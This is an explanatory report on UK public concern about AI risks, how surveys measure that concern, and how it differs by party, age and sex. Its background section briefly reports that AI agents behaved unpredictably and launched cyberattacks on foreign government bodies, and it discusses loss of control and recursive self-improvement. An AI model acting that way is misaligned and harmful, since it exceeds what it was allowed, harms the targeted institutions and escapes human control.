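# Public concern about AI risks in the UK and how it differs between groups of voters

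## Background: the risks, the parties and the elections

Polling companies, universities, charities and government departments have surveyed people in the United Kingdom about their worries over artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects. Many publish the answers by age, sex, region and party as well as for the whole country. One of the most detailed surveys of voters is the *UK AI Compass* (2026), run by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. The polling company YouGov collected the answers in December 2025, when Reform UK, a party of the populist right, led the polls and Keir Starmer was the Labour prime minister. A year later Labour has a different prime minister and leads the polls, so readers need to keep the survey's date in mind when they look at its results for "Labour voters" or "people leaving Labour".

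### The risks that surveys ask about

The AI risks that pollsters ask about have little in common beyond the technology. The risk to jobs is that employers use AI for work they now pay people to do, as when a company replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot. The risk to privacy is that companies or the state learn more about people than those people agreed to, for instance by running NHS patient records through a technology firm's system. A deepfake is an AI-generated picture, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Fraudsters use deepfakes to steal money, as the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Questions about children's safety cover both what chatbots say to children and what others do to children with AI. For example, a pupil can use a "nudification" tool to turn a classmate's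 photograph into a fake nude.

In a cyberattack, someone breaks into or disables computer systems, and AI can make this faster and cheaper. In November 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Biological misuse is the use of AI to help make or spread a dangerous germ or toxin. For example, a chatbot might help a would-be attacker work out why his virus culture keeps dying. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

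Loss of control is the risk that AI systems do things their makers did not intend and that people cannot stop them. Small cases already exist. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) cites reports that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from American companies had behaved unpredictably and launched cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. A much larger case would be an AI that designs its own successors without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that this prospect had come much closer in recent months (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

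Biological misuse and loss of control are both catastrophic risks, meaning that they could lead to mass death, the end of human control or human extinction. AI in control of nuclear weapons, another item on the UK AI Compass's list of fourteen, is also a catastrophic risk. Biological misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, but loss of control does not. When respondents are asked only whether AI "threatens humanity", each has to decide which of these to picture. Surveys from different dates are also harder to compare. People who answered a survey in December 2025 knew about deepfakes and chatbots, but the attack on the pensions department and the agents' attacks on foreign governments had not happened yet.

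### The parties

The House of Commons has 650 members, each representing one constituency. The candidate with the most votes in a constituency wins, even without a majority. This system long favoured two parties, Labour and the Conservatives. Labour, on the centre-left, grew out of the trade unions and supports public services and workers' rights. The Conservatives, on the centre-right, support lower taxes and private enterprise. They governed from 2010 to 2024, at first in coalition, and their leader is Kemi Badenoch.

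Reform UK is to the right of the Conservatives, above all on immigration. Its leader, Nigel Farage, campaigned for decades to take Britain out of the European Union, and the party began as the Brexit Party. Its economic position is harder to classify. In 2025, for example, Farage called for the state to take over British Steel. The Greens, who started as an environmental party, are on the left. Brookings' *Back to the future* (2026) describes their agenda since Zack Polanski became leader in September 2025 as populist and left-wing. The Liberal Democrats are in the centre or slightly left of it, and favour civil liberties and close ties with Europe.

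The usual list of parties also includes two left-leaning nationalist ones, the Scottish National Party (SNP), which wants an independent Scotland, and Plaid Cymru, which wants an independent Wales. Each stands candidates only in its own nation, so its share in a poll of the whole country is small even when it does well at home. Survation's *Two months of Burnham* (2026), a September 2026 poll, had the SNP on 3% and Plaid Cymru on 2%. In a sample of 2,000 people, 3% is 60 people, too few to say much about what SNP voters think. The same poll had Restore Britain, a new party to the right of Reform, on 2%.

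Most political polls cover Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) and leave out Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland has 18 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons and its own party system, divided mainly over whether to stay in the UK or join the Republic of Ireland. Labour and the Liberal Democrats don't contest those seats, so asking voters there to choose among the British parties would tell a pollster very little. Leaving Northern Ireland out hardly changes national figures, because fewer than 3% of UK residents live there.

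### From the 2024 election to December 2026

Labour, led by Starmer, won the general election of 4 July 2024 with 411 seats and 33.7% of the vote, a very large majority on a very low share. The Conservatives took 121 seats with 23.7%, their worst result ever. Reform UK came third in votes with 14.3% but won only five seats because its support was spread thinly across the country, while the Liberal Democrats won 72 with 12.2%. The Greens won four seats with 6.7%, the SNP won nine seats and Plaid Cymru won four. These are shares of the whole UK vote. Excluding Northern Ireland, Labour's share is about a point higher, which is the fairer figure to compare with a poll.

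Labour then lost support to several parties at once. According to Brookings, by early 2026 Reform had led the polls for more than a year, while the Greens regularly polled around 15% and had more members than the Conservatives. When fieldwork for the UK AI Compass began, the polling company Opinium had Reform on 31%, Labour on 21%, the Conservatives on 17%, the Greens on 13% and the Liberal Democrats on 11%, as listed in PolitPro's *Current election polls and polling data from Opinium*. YouGov (2026) concluded from a large study of voters that immigration was the key factor in Reform's rise.

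Two sets of elections tested these polls in the first half of 2026. In February the Greens won a by-election (a vote to fill a single vacant seat) in Gorton and Denton, in Greater Manchester. Reform came second and Labour, which had held the seat, came third. In May voters elected the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh parliament (the Senedd) and many English councils. Labour had come first in every previous Senedd election, but Cardiff University's *General Election Voting Intention* reported that Plaid Cymru was leading in December 2025, slightly ahead of Reform. The researchers warned that Welsh voters' intentions for the Commons were different, so a Welsh respondent's party can depend on which election the pollster asks about.

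Later in May, after several resignations from the government, Starmer's future was in doubt, as Freshfields' *King's Speech 2026* (2026) observed. Burnham, until then mayor of Greater Manchester, won the seat of Makerfield and replaced Starmer as prime minister in July.

Labour's polling improved with the change of leader. In August, Ipsos' *Can Reform rebound?* reported Labour on 28% and Reform on 25%, Labour's first lead in an Ipsos poll since the election. In the same research, 50% of people said they liked Burnham, against 24% for Farage, but seven in ten were dissatisfied with how the government was running the country. Survation's September poll put Labour eight points above its last reading under Starmer, a June figure that works out at 19%. YouGov was slower to find a change, and its *Voting intention, 27-28 September 2026* (2026) still put Reform a point ahead. Labour then led every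 poll in October, and much of its gain came from the Greens and Liberal Democrats, according to Jarvis's *Labour lead in every opinion poll carried out in October* (2026).

The size of Labour's current lead depends on the pollster. YouGov's *Voting intention, 29-30 November 2026* (2026) has Labour three points ahead, with Reform and the Conservatives level. Mahmood's *Labour hit highest polling in over two years* (2026) reports a Deltapoll survey from about the same date with Labour on 33% and Reform on 22%. The two polls agree on Reform but differ by eight points on Labour, more than chance alone would normally produce. Pollsters find and weight their respondents differently and make different assumptions about undecided voters, so it is safer to follow one company over time. Opinium had Reform ten points ahead in November 2025, and its *Voting intention 18th November 2026* (2026) has Labour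 eight points ahead.

| Date | Source | Labour | Reform UK | Conservatives | Liberal Democrats | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Election result, whole UK | 33.7% | 14.3% | 23.7% | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| November 2025 | Opinium, from PolitPro | 21% | 31% | 17% | 11% | 13% |
| September 2026 | Survation | 27% | 24% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| 27–28 September 2026 | YouGov | 24% | 25% | 19% | 12% | 11% |
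| 29–30 November 2026 | YouGov | 25% | 22% | 22% | 12% | 10% |

In the UK AI Compass survey, only about 44% of 2024 Labour voters would have voted Labour again, while Reform rose from 13% to 23% of the sample and the Greens from 6% to 16%. The UK AI Compass called Labour's decline the steepest midterm fall of any government since at least 1945 and considered it structurally different from ordinary midterm trouble. Labour's recovery under Burnham counts against the second judgement. In the sample, 33% recalled voting Labour in 2024 and 15% Conservative, a ratio of more than two to one, compared with about 1.4 to one at the election itself. Either the sample included too few Conservative voters or some of them misremembered their vote, so the survey's figures for party switching need to be read with care.

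### What the government has done about AI

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models. The King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, was more cautious and said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). No such law has followed, and the next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill (SCL, *King’s Speech 2026*, 2026). In September more than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Narayan argued that copyright law and a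 shortage of computing power already amounted to a ban. A technology lawyer whom Breese interviewed thought that this overstated the law and found nothing in it "framed specifically at frontier models".

Burnham's government has sought an international agreement instead. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers report incidents quickly and independent experts check their work. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in early December 2026 that a purely British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The main domestic legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services such as health, energy and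 water, and would require their operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Most of the state's knowledge of frontier models comes from the AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded in 2023. Its more than 100 technical specialists test new models for dangerous abilities and try out their safeguards, sometimes before release. In October 2026 they were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November that the institute, which is not a regulator, depends on the companies' goodwill for access and cannot make them hand over a model, disclose an incident or delay a launch.

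## How surveys measure concern, and how far subgroup figures can be trusted

Figures for concern about AI depend on how pollsters find respondents. Some pollsters invite people at randomly chosen addresses, while others advertise for volunteers and choose among those who sign up. The UK AI Compass used YouGov's volunteers.

### Random samples and volunteers

British Social Attitudes, a yearly survey by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), uses random selection. In 2025 NatCen drew 23,646 addresses at random from the Post Office's list and wrote to each, offering a shopping voucher of £10 to £20. *BSA 43* (Carabat, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4,727 people took part, about 11.7% of those eligible. At least one person took part in 16.6% of eligible households, compared with about 44% in 2019, when interviewers still visited homes. Although the addresses were chosen at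 random, the people living there decided for themselves whether to reply.

Finding people this way is expensive, so some companies keep a probability panel, whose randomly selected members answer many surveys. NatCen has built its Opinion Panel since 2015 from people who took part in studies such as British Social Attitudes. It interviews them online or by phone over about a month, usually 1,000 or 2,000 at a time. Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel by random postal invitation and gives a device and data to members without internet access. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a Tony Blair Institute report, used a sample of 3,727 KnowledgePanel members. Panels still lose people at every stage. Some people decline to join, and 24% of the members invited to a December 2025 Verian poll answered it, according to the company's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026).

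Anyone can join YouGov's opt-in panel. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company recruits members through advertising and partner websites, pays them in points, and invites a selection of them that resembles the population. The Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker Technical Report* puts the UK panel at over 400,000 active members. Surveying a panel like this is quick and cheap, but nobody knows how likely any given adult was to end up on it, so the mathematics of random sampling applies only approximately.

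NatCen argues that random recruitment avoids a bias built into commercial panels. YouGov answers that every method has its biases and that telephone pollsters typically reach fewer than one in ten of the people they try. NatCen's response rate is 11.7%, so it also depends heavily on statistical correction. But random selection prevents people from volunteering because they enjoy surveys or spend a lot of time online, and time spent online could well affect what they think of AI.

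### People who avoid technology

YouGov maintains that people with internet access now hold mostly the same views as people without it, but AI may be an exception. Gilbert and Zandermann found that 56% of people who did not use AI saw it as a risk to society, against 26% of weekly users. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's government tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, includes telephone interviews for people who hardly use the internet, and found more concern about AI among digitally disengaged people than in the online population. A newer survey for DSIT, the science and technology department, offers paper questionnaires.

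An online survey therefore probably understates concern, though not by much nationally. Suppose one adult in twenty never goes online, and concern in that group is 20 points higher than among everyone else. Leaving them out would lower the national figure by one point. The error would be larger in an age group where more people are offline. If one in five were offline and the gap were the same, the figure for that age group would be four points too low.

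### Weighting and its cost

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses. In its December poll, Verian interviewed 46 men aged 18 to 24 but needed 77 to match the population, so each counted, on average, as about 1.7 people. It interviewed 131 men aged 45 to 54 but needed 108, so each counted, on average, as about 0.8.

Carabat and colleagues describe a longer weighting procedure for British Social Attitudes. NatCen writes to more addresses in deprived areas, so the first weight corrects for their overrepresentation. Households in areas with more homeowners and professionals are more likely to reply, so NatCen uses a statistical model to estimate each kind of household's chance of replying and gives more weight to those less likely to reply. A second model adjusts for people who did not take part in households where someone else did. Finally, NatCen adjusts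 the whole sample to match official figures for age, sex, education, housing, ethnicity, employment and region.

Weighting corrects a sample only for the traits that the pollster includes, as YouGov acknowledges. A 75-year-old who joins an online panel may feel quite differently about AI from one who would never join, and giving the first person's answers more weight doesn't correct for that difference.

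Weighting also makes a sample less precise, because the result depends more on a few people. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which for weighting alone is roughly:

design effect = n × (sum of the squared weights) ÷ (sum of the weights)²

where n is the number of respondents. If half of a sample of 1,000 have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the design effect is 1.25. The sample is then about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 800.

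### The design and funding of the UK AI Compass

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) describes a survey of 2,911 UK adults on YouGov's panel, who answered between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Daniel Stone heads Diffusion.Au, one of the two organisations behind the survey. The sample included boosts (deliberately enlarged subgroups) of 250 Black adults, 250 Asian adults and 400 voters in marginal seats, those won by under three percentage points in 2024. The summary uses "South-East Asian" instead of "Asian", but the methods chapter uses "Asian", which is more likely to be right because Britain's South-East Asian population is much smaller.

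The team weighted the sample by gender, age, region, ethnicity and education using raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait after another and repeats the cycle until all of them match. It gave a weight of zero to the 137 respondents who would not give their ethnicity or education, which left 2,774. Stone calls this the effective base, but it is only a count of the people who remained. The five traits do not include whether a respondent lives in a marginal seat, so voters in those seats may count for more than their share in the national figures unless the team corrected for this in some other way.

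YouGov's volunteers do not seem to have been unusually keen on AI. About 60% of them had used an AI tool, while about two-thirds of people in Verian's random-sample poll the same month used AI at least occasionally. Both pollsters interviewed people only online, so comparing their results can't show what offline people think.

In April 2026 Stone moderated five online focus groups with a total of 48 people. The team had already sorted respondents into six attitude groups, or "mindsets", using latent class analysis, a method for finding people with similar patterns of answers. Four of the focus groups each drew on one mindset. The fifth consisted of women in seats Labour held narrowly who were thinking of leaving the party. The two mindsets without a focus group make up 40% of adults. One of them, the Disengaged Traditionalists, is the largest of the six and the least likely to have used AI.

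The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, funded Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, whose website describes the survey as a partnership with the foundation. Stone thanks two of the foundation's staff for guidance and support, but states that it had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions. The report advises politicians, funders and regulators on how to hold a "pro-regulation coalition" together and which messages to use. This advocacy is a reason to check the headlines Stone draws from the answers YouGov collected, though not to doubt the answers themselves.

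Some of those headlines don't match the tables. Diffusion reports on its website that only one in seven of Labour's 2024 voters are staying with the party. That figure comes from Labour's 14% share of the whole sample, and the proportion of its 2024 voters who stayed was about three times as high. The website also gives the share of Labour voters who want to rein in US technology billionaires as 73%, while Stone's report gives it as 62%. One figure may count current supporters and the other 2024 voters.

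### Margins of error

A margin of error is the range within which chance alone would usually keep a survey's result. For a simple random sample, the margin at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the proportion giving an answer and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters usually quote that case. With 2,774 people it comes to ±1.9 points. Stone reports ±2.7, and turning the formula round shows how many people in a simple random sample would give that margin:

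n = (1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.027)² ≈ 1,317

Dividing the sample size of 2,774 by the effective sample size of 1,317 gives a design effect of about 2.1, so the boosts and weighting have in effect halved the sample. Correcting a subgroup's margin of error for this means multiplying it by the square root of 2.1, or about 1.45.

| Respondents | Example | Simple random sample | With a design effect of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
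| 2,774 | Everyone | ±1.9 | ±2.7 |
| 1,387 | Half the sample, roughly all women | ±2.6 | ±3.8 |
| 400 | The marginal-seat boost | ±4.9 | ±7.1 |
| 308 | The smallest mindset | ±5.6 | ±8.1 |
| 140 | Roughly the number expected in Wales | ±8.3 | ±12.0 |

If 60% of 140 people say they are worried, the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 72%. The correction for the design effect is approximate, because the effect in a subgroup depends on how much the weights vary within it. Black respondents, for instance, probably have fairly similar weights because the boost enlarged the whole group, so their margin of error may be smaller than the one in the table.

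A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's figure because chance affects both. The gap's margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For women and men that is about ±5.4 points, so the ten-point gap in concern that Stone reports is larger than chance would normally produce. For two subgroups of 140 people each, the margin on the gap is ±17 points.

Stone finds it counterintuitive that fewer parents (38%) than non-parents (41%) worry about AI's effect on children, and suggests that campaigns about protecting children may appeal most to non-parents. But the margin of error on that gap would be over five points even if parents were exactly half the sample, the split that gives the most precise comparison, so a three-point difference is no evidence that the two groups differ.

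Changes over time have the same problem. In an example from the LSE, a Conservative lead appeared to grow by 3.8 points between polls, more than the usual three-point margin of error, but a proper calculation put the change between −1.4 and +9.1 points. Making many comparisons can also mislead. The UK AI Compass data has 773 variables, and in every hundred comparisons where no real difference exists, about five will appear statistically significant at the 95% level by chance.

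None of these margins covers errors from reaching the wrong people or asking a poor question. The British Polling Council, the pollsters' association, compared past polls with election results and concluded that a party's true support has a nine in ten chance of being within four points of a poll's figure and a two in three chance of being within two. Pollsters can check voting polls for such errors against election results, but they have no equivalent check for polls about concern over AI.

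### Remembering a past vote

Surveys of voters who have changed party rely on what people say about how they voted last time. According to *How weighting by past vote can improve estimates of voting intentions*, people misreport their past vote because they forget, bring it into line with their present one, or prefer an answer that sounds better. When YouGov asked a group in 2019 how they had voted in 2017, the share who said Labour was seven points lower than when the same people had told YouGov their vote at the time.

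Among UK AI Compass respondents who recalled voting, about 18% said they had voted Conservative and 40% Labour. The parties' actual vote shares at the election were 23.7% and 33.7%, so the survey figure is about six points too low for the Conservatives and six points too high for Labour. The survey also gives a Conservative figure of 14.7%, but this is not directly comparable with the election result because it is a share of all respondents, including the 17% who said they had not voted.

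Stone attributes the mismatch to faulty memory and considers it unrelated to sample quality. But faulty memory doesn't explain the Labour figure well. Labour was very unpopular by December 2025, and YouGov's experiment suggests that people who desert a party tend to forget having voted for it. Forgetting would reduce the number of Labour votes people reported, yet the sample has too many. People sometimes claim to have backed the winner, which could account for part of the excess, but the sample probably also contained too many Labour voters. The British Polling Council's *Press releases* describe a long-term tendency for final election polls to overstate Labour and understate the Conservatives, which continued in 2024. Verian's random-sample panel had the same excess before weighting, with Labour voters making up about 40% of those with a recorded vote.

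Verian corrects for this by weighting to the election result, including the many adults who did not vote. Its targets cover Great Britain, while the UK AI Compass covers the whole UK, but that makes little difference to the comparison.

| Vote in 2024, as a share of all adults | UK AI Compass | Verian before weighting | Verian after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not vote | 17% | 27% | 46% |
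| Labour | 33% | 29% | 19% |
| Conservative | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| Reform UK | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Liberal Democrat | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| Green | 6% | 5% | 4% |

Non-voters are the most underrepresented group in the sample. If their concern about AI were ten points below that of voters, raising their share of the sample from 17% to 46% would lower the national figure by about three points. Correcting the balance between Labour and Conservative voters would change it by well under one point, even if concern differed by ten points between the two groups.

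Weighting to past vote can also introduce error, because some people misreport how they voted. In 2019 YouGov weighted one poll twice, once using votes recorded in 2017 and once using votes recalled in 2019. The choice changed Labour's share by three points and determined whether Labour or the Brexit Party led. YouGov can often avoid this problem because it keeps members' earlier answers. The Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods* lists past vote among the traits YouGov uses in Britain. The UK AI Compass did not weight to past vote. Its figures for people leaving Labour also miss anyone who left but doesn't remember or admit having voted for the party.

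### What the questions measure

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, so asking whether they agree that AI threatens humanity will usually produce more worried answers than asking them to choose between that view and its opposite. The second format, called forced choice, leaves out positions in between. In the UK AI Compass, respondents had to choose between strong laws and trusting companies without "more rules", and 85% chose laws. Someone who wanted a few modest rules had to pick a side or say they were unsure.

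Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, instead gave members of the NatCen panel a list of things that might make them more comfortable with AI and let them tick as many as they liked. Laws and regulations were ticked by 72%, up from 62% in the previous survey. Stone treats the 85% as the latest point in this series and denies that the wording caused the rise. The increase from 62% to 72% is good evidence of a change because the question stayed the same, but the new question could account for all of the further increase to 85%.

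Forced-choice questions also hide mixed feelings. Stone asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, and 69% said concerned. In the NatCen panel survey, which let people tick both benefits and worries, 89% ticked faster identification of wanted criminals and missing people as a benefit of police facial recognition, and 57% ticked over-reliance on it as a worry, so at least 46% must have ticked both. But people can tick only what is on the list. Sippy and colleagues left job losses off the list for cancer scans, and inaccuracy and discrimination off the list for chatbots such as ChatGPT. An open question, which people answer in their own words, avoids this problem but misses worries that don't come to mind at once.

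The share of people reported as "concerned" can also depend on which answers the analyst counts. On AI and personal privacy, 36% of the UK AI Compass sample were extremely concerned. The figure rises to 64% when the "very" concerned are included, 82% with the "moderately" concerned, and 93% with the "slightly" concerned. Stone writes that the top three levels together produce a majority even for the lowest-ranked items, but in his chart they total 48% for the replacement of high-paying jobs and 39% for the lowest item, "Improve our quality of life". The last result is hard to interpret because respondents were asked how worried they were about a benefit.

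Even when carefully worded, questions like these measure concern but not salience, which is how highly people rank an issue among those that matter most to them. Measuring salience takes a different question, such as "What are the most important issues facing the country?" Someone who is extremely concerned about deepfakes may still answer with prices and hospitals. Stone argues that AI is already part of such issues, because people meet it in pricing, hiring and NHS appointments without recognising it. If so, a person turned down for a mortgage by a credit-scoring program might answer "housing", and the pollster could not tell that AI was involved.

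## National surveys: how much concern, and among whom

The share of adults who give a worried answer to general questions about AI ranges from under four in ten to about seven in ten. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked people in Great Britain to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. It found that 38% saw more risks, 13% saw more benefits and 43% thought the two were equal. The UK AI Compass asked in late 2025 whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI's future, and 69% said concerned. Both figures can be right, because someone who thinks the risks and benefits are equal may still be more worried than excited. Concern about a specific danger can be higher still. YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could threaten humanity.

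### The main surveys side by side

ONS randomly sampled people who had answered one of its earlier surveys, and 40% replied. Given that history, they were probably more willing to answer surveys than the general public. In the same month, the polling company Deltapoll questioned 2,055 UK adults for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a separate project on jobs, used an Opinium sample of 2,000 people from April, weighted by past vote as well as the usual traits.

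The science and technology department's survey (DSIT, 2026) was by far the largest, with usable answers from 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses. At least one person replied in 25% of households, compared with 16.6% for British Social Attitudes. About one in nine completed questionnaires were on paper, so the survey also covers people who avoid the internet. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which also produced the 72% figure for laws and regulations. Gilbert and Zandermann used Ipsos's randomly recruited panel.

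| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatCen | Oct–Nov 2024 | 3,513, random panel | Concern about particular uses | 59% concerned about AI in welfare decisions |
| Gilbert and Zandermann | May–June 2025 | 3,727, random panel | Risk or opportunity for the economy | 39% risk, 20% opportunity |
| UK AI Compass | Nov–Dec 2025 | 2,911, opt-in panel | More concerned or more excited | 69% concerned, 19% excited |
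| DSIT | Nov 2025–Mar 2026 | 30,698, random addresses | Which risks, from a list | 74% inaccurate information, 3% no concerns |
| King's College London, jobs | April 2026 | 2,000, Opinium | "I am afraid of AI" | 41% agree, 28% disagree |
| ONS | June 2026 | 3,510, random from past respondents | More risks, more benefits or equal | 38% risks, 13% benefits, 43% equal |
| King's College London, with Deltapoll | June 2026 | 2,055, Deltapoll | More risks or more benefits | 52% risks, 34% benefits |

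YouGov and Ipsos published further results in the autumn of 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about the technology, so it may have recorded a temporary peak in concern. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons still use it every week. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most people think badly of AI companies, though tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five people aren't fans of the AI giants. People can dislike a company without worrying about its product, so these results don't measure concern about AI. Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety in Britain about technology in general, rather than AI specifically.

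### Why two surveys from the same month disagree

ONS and King's College London asked nearly the same question in June 2026, but their figures for "more risks" are 14 points apart. The most likely reason is the "equal" answer, which 43% of people chose in the ONS survey. In Deltapoll's survey for King's, 86% chose one side or the other, leaving 14% for all other answers, including "don't know". Deltapoll therefore either left out an "equal" option or presented it in a way that led few people to choose it.

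The share choosing "more risks" is 14 points higher in the Deltapoll result than in the ONS one, and the share choosing "more benefits" is 21 points higher. As a rough guide, if the samples were otherwise alike, people who answer "equal" would lean slightly towards the benefits when they have to choose. There is no sign that the ONS middle category contains a large worried group.

Opinium's April survey for King's asked whether AI "has more disadvantages than advantages", and 41% agreed, 19% disagreed and 33% neither agreed nor disagreed. This is close to the ONS result, although people often agree with statements put to them in surveys. So about four in ten adults think AI does more harm than good when they can easily avoid taking sides, and about half do when they can't.

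Answers to DSIT's survey also clustered in the middle. DSIT asked people to rate AI's overall impact on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and 58% chose a number from 4 to 7. The most common answer was 5, just below the midpoint of 5.5, though many people probably think of 5 as the middle. Only 8% gave the lowest score and 2% the highest.

### What people worry about

The most common concerns are false information and loss of privacy. ONS asked how AI could harm respondents' own lives, and 81% chose difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of their data without consent, and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime. When DSIT asked about risks in general, inaccurate information ranked first, followed by privacy and security (69%), the spread of false or misleading information (64%), job losses (63%) and deliberately misleading images or videos (62%). In the UK AI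 Compass, 51% were extremely concerned about deepfakes, more than about any other item.

The figures on jobs depend heavily on the wording. The UK AI Compass found that 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Opinium's survey for King's offered a stronger statement, that AI would "eliminate far more jobs than it creates" and lead to widespread unemployment, and 57% chose it. Only 17% chose the opposite view, that AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, and 26% didn't know. Because the wording differed, the lower figure doesn't mean that people became less worried about jobs between December and April.

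### Whether concern is rising

Measuring a trend requires asking similar samples the same question at different times. The DSIT survey and King's jobs survey are both the first of their kind, and the UK AI Compass has run only once. In July 2024, ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reported that people were more likely than not to expect AI to make things better for themselves and for society. Comparing that result with the 69% from the UK AI Compass can't establish a collapse in optimism, because the two surveys asked different questions. Many people were already worried about jobs in 2024, when 66% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment.

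The ONS series gives the best evidence. The share of people who saw more risks than benefits in AI was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. ONS shows people a short definition of AI with examples before asking the question, and in November 2024 it added self-driving vehicles to the examples. Some of the 13-point rise after August 2024 could therefore come from people thinking about self-driving vehicles.

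The answers to a second ONS question largely remove that doubt. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally was 14% in November 2023, 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026, and the last two surveys used the same definition. The share rose faster in the ten months between those two surveys than in the 21 months before. Over the whole period, the share who expected to benefit barely changed, from 38% to 36%, while the neutral group shrank from 47% to 37%. On balance, pessimism grew mainly because fewer people were neutral.

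King's College London's surveys show a change in the same direction as the ONS's, but they are weaker evidence and would prove little alone. The share seeing more risks rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, and the share seeing more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. If both samples had about 2,000 people, the margin of error on a change would be about three points for simple random samples, and over four with a design effect as large as the UK AI Compass's. The rise may also have been smaller than in the ONS data because King's didn't offer "equal" as an answer. Someone who leaned slightly towards the risks in 2023 would already have counted as "more risks" for King's, but could have answered "equal" to the ONS and moved later.

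NatCen asked about particular uses of AI in 2022/23 and again in late 2024, and concern grew for five of the six comparable uses. It grew most for AI that assesses who qualifies for welfare payments, from 44% to 59%. Concern about driverless cars did not increase, so the change to the ONS definition is less likely to explain the whole rise.

All the figures in the table predate the November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, so current concern could well be higher.

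### Age

Older people are more worried than younger people in some surveys but not in others. In the UK AI Compass, 63% of people aged 18 to 24 were concerned, compared with 58% of those aged 35 to 44 and 78% of over-55s. Gilbert and Zandermann called age the strongest predictor of attitudes. They reported that 16% of people aged 16 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk, compared with 41% of those aged 65 to 74. But the ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits.

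| ONS, June 2026 | 16–29 | 30–49 | 50–69 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to benefit them | 47% | 45% | 28% | 16% |
| Think AI could increase their access to learning | 41% | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| Think AI could put their job at risk | 47% | 49% | 24% | 4% |
| See no possible negative impact on their life | 5% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| Would trust AI with medical diagnosis and treatment decisions | 13% | 17% | 21% | 29% |
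| Have not knowingly used AI in the past year | 20% | 18% | 39% | 66% |

The ONS figures suggest why the surveys disagree. Young adults expect to gain more from AI but also have more to lose, so a question that balances risks against benefits shows little difference by age. The UK AI Compass set concern against excitement, so a retired person who expects no benefit from AI is likely to answer "concerned" even if the worry is mild. The age comparison in Gilbert and Zandermann's summary is also tied to whether AI is a risk or an opportunity "to them personally", which depends partly on how much people expect to gain.

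Younger people can also be less worried about a specific harm. DSIT found that 38% of those aged 16 to 19 were very concerned about harmful AI-generated content, compared with 57% of all adults. This was the lowest figure for any age group, but another 39% of these teenagers were somewhat concerned, so most still worried. Medicine is an exception to older people's wariness. The over-70s were more than twice as likely as the under-30s to trust AI with diagnosis and treatment, though they trusted it much less with customer service.

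### Women and men

Nearly every survey finds women more negative about AI than men. In the ONS survey, 42% of women and 34% of men saw more risks than benefits. In Opinium's survey for King's, 18% of women and 30% of men considered AI positive for humanity. Even among university students, who are unusually keen on AI, 52% of men but fewer than 40% of women agreed that it is positive for humanity.

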